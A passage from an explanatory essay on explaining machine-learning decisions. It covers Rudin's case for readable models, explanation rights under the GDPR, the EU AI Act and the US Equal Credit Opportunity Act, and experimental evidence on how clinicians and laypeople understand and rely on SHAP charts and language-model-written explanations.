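The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs, because if it were right about all of them, it could replace the model. If a surrogate agrees with a classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong about the classifier's decision for one applicant in ten, and those applicants have no way of knowing.

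This argument is strong against global surrogates but weaker against contributions, which do not try to imitate the model. B's Shapley values from (1, 1, 1), for example, correctly divide the difference between two outputs.

Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate. For tables of meaningful features, she finds that simple models often do about as well once someone has prepared the data carefully. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. But the evidence varies by dataset. In the household income data that Liu and colleagues studied, a single readable tree did far worse than the large ensemble, although ten rules extracted from the ensemble did nearly as well as it did. Lenders should at least try a readable model before assuming they need an opaque one. The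 case for readable models is harder to make for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

A readable model also helps the lender, because anyone looking at the loan formula can see that it approves some people with no income, and can fix this before it does any harm. But a readable model doesn't by itself give B an explanation. The formula min(x1, 1) + x2·x3 would mean little to most applicants, and someone would still have to pick out the payment record and compare B with a person who got the loan.

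### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this did not create a legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that the GDPR does give people that right.

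In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This is a kind of feature-importance statement, and an Austrian court found it insufficient because CK could not tell from it how the company had arrived at her score. An expert appointed by another Austrian court recommended disclosing the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

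According to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice instead ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate, though not compulsory, to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

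Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

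Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but the effect on Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the amendment by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but those sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so applicants may not be able to rely on the right before that date.

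American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, describes lenders' current duties in its examiner manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

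The agency's official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires each reason to be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, even if its connection with creditworthiness is not obvious to the applicant. It therefore puts faithfulness before plausibility. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". B's letter could therefore say only "payment record", which would give B something to check but would not tell B that the record alone decided the matter.

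The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are the interventional Shapley values with the chosen group as the baseline and the signs reversed.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 10 for payment record. People who barely pass average 45 and 20, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in income, 15 points against 10. All applicants average 35 and 25, so compared with them the larger shortfall is in payment record, 15 points against 5. Other methods are acceptable if they give results substantially similar to either of these. Comparing the applicant with someone who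 scores zero on both would not qualify, because it shows no shortfall and so gives no reason for refusal.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars applying these duties to complex algorithms. In the first, it warned that a lender cannot excuse itself by calling its technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" (Federal Register, 2025).

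Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a similar circular in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and a trade article is weaker evidence than an official text. The Act and its implementing regulation impose the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, so that duty does not depend on any of these circulars.

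## How people perform when shown feature scores

The law can make a lender give reasons, but only experiments can show whether reasons help the people who read them. These experiments measure four outcomes, which papers often mix:

- *Liking*: whether people find an explanation clear, useful or trustworthy.
- *Understanding*: whether they know what the scores mean or can predict what the model would do with a different input.
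- *Appropriate reliance*: whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
- *Decision quality*: whether they make more correct decisions.

An explanation that does well on one outcome, such as user satisfaction, may do badly on another, such as the accuracy of users' decisions. Suppose the loan model mistakenly approves the applicant with a clean record, savings of 1.6 and no income. A chart accurately shows the loan officer that savings and payment record led to the approval. The officer finds the chart clear and signs the approval.

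### Better decisions, mostly because of the prediction

The best evidence is on decision quality. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, separate groups worked with and without explanations, and participants chose between two options, one of them correct. Haag reports the results as standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average accuracy by the spread of accuracy among individuals.

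| People who saw a prediction with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| people who had no AI support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| people who saw the prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a random person with an explained prediction does better than a random person without AI about 64% of the time. A difference of 0.09 lowers this to about 53%. The comparison with no AI includes the effect of the prediction itself, so only the smaller difference measures what explanations add.

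Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk, mostly because of unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the average effect was 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in the low-risk studies and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Haag found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results.

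Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task. The data also fit a simpler reading, which is that the gain is small almost everywhere. Five unusual results out of 68 accounted for most of the variation between studies, and without them the average was still only 0.10. (Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so this is suggestive at best.)

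The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with showing the prediction alone, feature scores raised accuracy by 0.11, examples of similar cases raised it by 0.07, and counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be somewhat better or worse than feature scores. The participants were also judging cases, whereas applicant B wants to know what to do about a refusal, so a counterfactual could be what B needs even if it is useless for judging cases.

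### Following advice more closely

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) studied reliance on AI advice in an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about each fictitious patient, saw an AI system's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three formats, with six patients for each: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation in words.

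*Weight of advice* measures how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

(final decision − initial decision)/(advice − initial decision).

If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, is advised to order four, and settles on three, the weight of advice is 0.5.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, all participants (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
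| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score, faculty | 24.6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Trust score, fellows | 27.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Trust score, residents | 25.7 | 28.8 | 31.0 |

Faculty, the most senior doctors, gave the bare result the least weight and changed the most when they saw explanations. The increases among fellows and in the surgical departments could be due to chance. In the surgical departments, the weight of advice was 0.48 for the bare result, 0.50 with SHAP, and 0.58 with both SHAP and the text. Participants found the system no more complex with the extra material, and their average agreement that they felt "very confident" using it rose from 2.75 to 3.49 out of 5.

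These effects on liking and reliance are large, but a higher weight of advice is an improvement only when the advice is good. If the patient in the example needed two units, the doctor who moved to three made a worse decision, yet the change raises the weight of advice just as a correct one would. It is also unclear what the SHAP chart contributed to the best-liked format, because nobody saw the clinical text without it. Each clinician saw all three formats, so the bare result may have looked worse by comparison.

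### Reading a ranking without knowing what it measures

People can often find the most important feature in a chart without knowing what its number means. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested both skills using QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students each read about four fictitious patients, two with SHAP charts and two with *occlusion* scores, which come from removing one feature at a time. Half the participants saw the occlusion scores as a chart and half as sentences.

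72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly identified the most important feature for at least three of the four patients. Participants then had to pick the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options, so they had a 25% chance of guessing correctly. A typical participant was right 24% to 39% of the time, depending on the group and the kind of score. Only the students reading occlusion scores did clearly better than chance.

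Participants also rated their own understanding from 0 to 10, and these ratings were much more favourable than the test results:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

For the public, format mattered more than content. Replacing SHAP with simpler scores made no difference when both were shown as charts, but putting the simpler scores into words raised the rating by about a point. The students rated the occlusion chart and text almost equally. Trust also differed between the groups. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while students clearly trusted only the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in words because they saw no way to phrase it that was both simple and accurate.

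Simple wording can also encourage readers to add up effects that overlap. One patient in the study had a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the sentences, difficulty swallowing raised this risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while body mass index lowered it by 2.2. Each statement is correct by itself, but together they add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk, because of the same double counting that gave applicant A's savings and payment record a full point each. SHAP avoids this error, but its numbers are harder to put into a sentence.

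A smaller study suggests that novices are more easily satisfied with explanations than experts are. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, added permutation importance, partial dependence plots and KernelSHAP to a program for training models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used it. All 20 generated and analysed a permutation importance chart, 18 did so for partial dependence and 16 for KernelSHAP. The novices rated the explanations higher, especially for usefulness, accuracy and trust, while the experts more often wanted more detail.

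The difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082). If the difference is real, the people least able to spot a misleading score were the most willing to trust one. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved users' confidence in the model, but the study had no comparison group because every participant saw explanations.

### Clinicians: expert in the subject, not in the method

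Doctors and nurses fall between engineers and laypeople. They know which features ought to matter for a patient, but few know how a Shapley value divides an output or what baseline it uses. They are therefore much better at judging whether an explanation is plausible than whether it is faithful to the model.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany (twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. For one patient, the participants compared a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an *anchor*, a short rule stating which feature values are enough to produce the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the quick overview from its coloured bars, and ten said that the explanation matched their own clinical judgement.

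Seven participants were unsure about something basic, such as what a SHAP value was, until the interviewer explained it. Six mistook the counterfactuals, which were three separate hypothetical patients, for one patient's results over time.

Participants were sharp critics of the explanations when medical knowledge was enough to judge them. One cardiologist objected to a counterfactual with a sodium level of 155, calling it "incompatible with life". The same cardiologist worried that another counterfactual, which raised the patient's haemoglobin, might lead someone to order an inappropriate transfusion.

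These interviews cannot show whether clinicians would notice a bad prediction. Haas and colleagues asked two experienced cardiologists to check beforehand that the case and its explanations were medically plausible. This was sensible for interviews about formats, but it meant that no participant saw a chart that made a wrong prediction look reasonable. Participants also did not have to make a decision.

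Clinicians often rate explanations favourably, but asking them how useful an explanation is is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.6 and 4.6, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit. According to Rago and colleagues, an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues with intensive care doctors found that feature scores did not improve prescribing decisions compared with the prediction alone. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) add that, in the same work, how useful doctors said an explanation was did not correlate with how much it influenced them.

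Feature scores do not always influence people. Rago and colleagues describe two earlier studies of British general practitioners using QCancer. In one, seeing the tool's risk estimate changed how inclined the doctors were to refer a patient in 26% of cases, but reversed the decision in only 3%. In the other, adding a chart of feature weights did not increase the doctors' trust in the tool or their use of it.

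### When the model is wrong

*Overreliance* means following a model when it is wrong. Explanations can increase it and still raise average accuracy, if they also persuade people to accept more of the model's correct answers. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
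| Prediction with explanation | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85 |

Feature scores can make people more accurate overall but less likely to catch the model's mistakes. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the model's output, but overruled its errors less often. Whether such a trade-off is acceptable depends on the errors. If accuracy rises by seven points but people accept six of the model's ten mistakes instead of four, the gain may not be worth it when those mistakes are missed cancers.

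At a hospital in Pavia, Italy, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed (*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*). Each doctor saw ten real cases with three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some were. The doctors still agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), even if they accepted every correct one.

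Doctors with more years in their speciality tended to agree with the predictions more often. Two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of them, and the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. With only ten doctors, these patterns could easily be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether the explanations caused the agreement, because no doctor saw the predictions without them. The same doctors might have agreed just as often with the prediction alone. Every doctor also saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up trust. The cases the model got wrong seem to have been borderline, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, so agreeing with the model may sometimes have been reasonable. Bergomi and colleagues describe the result as a sign of possible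 overreliance, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Haag describes an investment task, studied by Bauer and colleagues, in which feature explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information. This sometimes made their decisions worse. People can carry the altered weights over to their own judgement, so the effect can go beyond accepting a wrong answer. A loan officer who keeps seeing large scores for savings might start to neglect income, even when assessing an applicant without the model.

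The flawed approval at the start of this section shows why a faithful score may not prevent overreliance. Measured from (0, 0, 0), the contributions of income, savings and payment record are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. An officer who asks why income contributes nothing will find the problem. But the chart shows bars only for the two features that support the approval, and the missing income appears as an empty row. Software that lists only the largest scores would omit that row.

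### Putting the scores into words

Many people find charts of scores hard to read, so researchers have begun to use large language models to describe them. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a tool that sends SHAP values and charts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with each feature's meaning, the model's purpose and the type of reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood the chart alone, the chart with a generic description, and the chart with the tailored text.

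On a scale from 1 to 5, the laypeople's average rating rose from 1.55 for the chart to 2.64 with the generic text and 3.28 with the tailored text, which is only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors' average rose from 3.25 to 4.2, with little difference between the two texts. They preferred short explanations. Some participants valued reading an explanation in their own language.

All of these ratings measure how well participants felt they understood, and nobody tested what they had learned. The laypeople's agreement that the explanation helped them understand the decision rose by 1.4 points from the chart to the tailored text, while their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose by 2.2. With five people, the difference between the two increases may be chance, but it would be worrying if confidence grew faster than understanding.

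The texts can also be wrong. In early trials, the language model sometimes confused the SHAP chart symbols for the average prediction over the dataset and the prediction for the individual patient, so Dwiyanti and colleagues defined both symbols in the instructions. Newer language models probably make fewer such mistakes.

A subtler problem is that the language model can add medically sensible claims that do not come from the scores. In one published example, the tool wrote that a patient's high level of the liver enzyme GGT might indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The dataset contained laboratory results and basic personal details, but nothing about drinking. The SHAP value showed only that the enzyme level had raised the predicted risk. The language model supplied a possible cause from general medical knowledge, and a patient could not tell which part of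 the sentence described the classifier.

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, explained the settings that a program recommended for an ore-crushing machine. They calculated how much each change in the ore and the production targets had contributed to the new settings, and GPT-5 turned the results into text for the operators. In one case the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. The text attributed a reduction of about 3.5 bar to a coarser product target and an increase of about 0.5 bar to coarser ore. A reader can check that these add up to the 3 bar drop. The baseline is the machine's previous state, which is probably the comparison an operator has in mind.

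Three engineering experts gave informal feedback and found the texts helpful and accurate, but they skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. One could not follow the section explaining the SHAP values, so Darm and colleagues removed the raw values, put a one-sentence summary at the top and rounded the numbers. These changes are reasonable for a busy operator, but someone who reads only a recommendation and one confident sentence is unlikely to notice if the reason is wrong.

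Explanations in words may be more persuasive than they should be. Rago and colleagues cite a study of automated financial advice in which such explanations increased trust more than charts did. The trade publication DHInsights (August 2026) described a *Nature Medicine* experiment in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged photographs of skin lesions, with help ranging from a bare prediction to text written by a language model. It reported that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, because people can find them too persuasive.

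### Training and layered displays

A little instruction in how to read the scores clears up some confusion. Most of the cardiovascular staff found the SHAP chart intuitive once an interviewer had explained its labels.

But the doctors in Pavia had watched a video about the prediction task and how to read each kind of explanation, and they still accepted most of the wrong predictions. To learn when to distrust the model, doctors would probably also need practice on cases where it fails, with feedback after each decision. Neither the German interviews nor the Italian study compared trained with untrained readers, so how much training helps remains unknown.

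A *layered display* shows a short explanation first and offers more detail on request. Eight of the 15 people whom Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted several explanations combined. They typically suggested showing SHAP by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click. This would suit doctors with little time and let each user choose how much detail to see. The participants also asked for simpler additions, such as the normal range for each blood value and its change over time.

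The weakness of this design is that the doctor must decide when to look further. Participants said they would open the counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful. A wrong prediction with a plausible chart would not seem doubtful, so the doctor would never open the counterfactuals that might expose the error. A safer design might show them automatically when the model is uncertain or the patient is unlike those in the training data. Haas and colleagues did not test any layered display.

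Many people also skip optional explanations. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied a Taiwanese hospital that replaced manual rosters with an AI system. Each nurse could see SHAP explanations of the workload predictions behind the assignments, but only 82 of 156 nurses looked at them regularly.

Nurses who looked at the SHAP scores more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456. Shia and colleagues take this as support for explainability, but satisfied nurses may have used more of the system's functions. Nurses' average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 under the new system. The system also shared night and weekend shifts more fairly and made fewer errors, which could explain the rise even if the SHAP scores had no effect.

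Another approach is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the model's. Bergomi and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' decisions before and after each explanation, mainly to study reliance better. This might also reduce overreliance by giving doctors a view of their own to defend. Participants in the blood-product experiment made their own judgements first, but still moved most of the way to the advice when it came with a clinical interpretation.

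### Telling understanding from confidence

Fluent text makes people feel that they understand. An experiment could test whether they actually do by giving one group an accurate explanation and another a false one that reads just as well. For applicant B, the accurate version might read, "We refused your application because of your payment record. While the record is bad, your savings do not count." The false version would blame low savings in the same style. A third group would see only the refusal, and a fourth would see a chart of the scores.

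Everyone would then answer questions about the model, such as what would happen if B's savings doubled (nothing would change) or if the record were clean (the application would be approved). They would also state how confident they were and judge some new applications, including a few that the model gets wrong. If readers of the accurate text answer more questions correctly than readers of the chart, they have learned something from the text. If the false text raises confidence just as much as the accurate one, that confidence comes from the writing and isn't evidence of what people know.

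Most studies don't test people with false explanations, though the survey of data scientists did something similar with manipulated charts. Laypeople have less knowledge to check an explanation against, so they would presumably find a false one even harder to detect than the data scientists did.

To measure decision quality, such an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.09, Haag's estimate of what explanations add. The two studies of language-model summaries had seven and three participants. Understanding should be easier to measure, because a good text could improve people's answers far more than it improves their decisions. A few dozen people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5 or 0.6.
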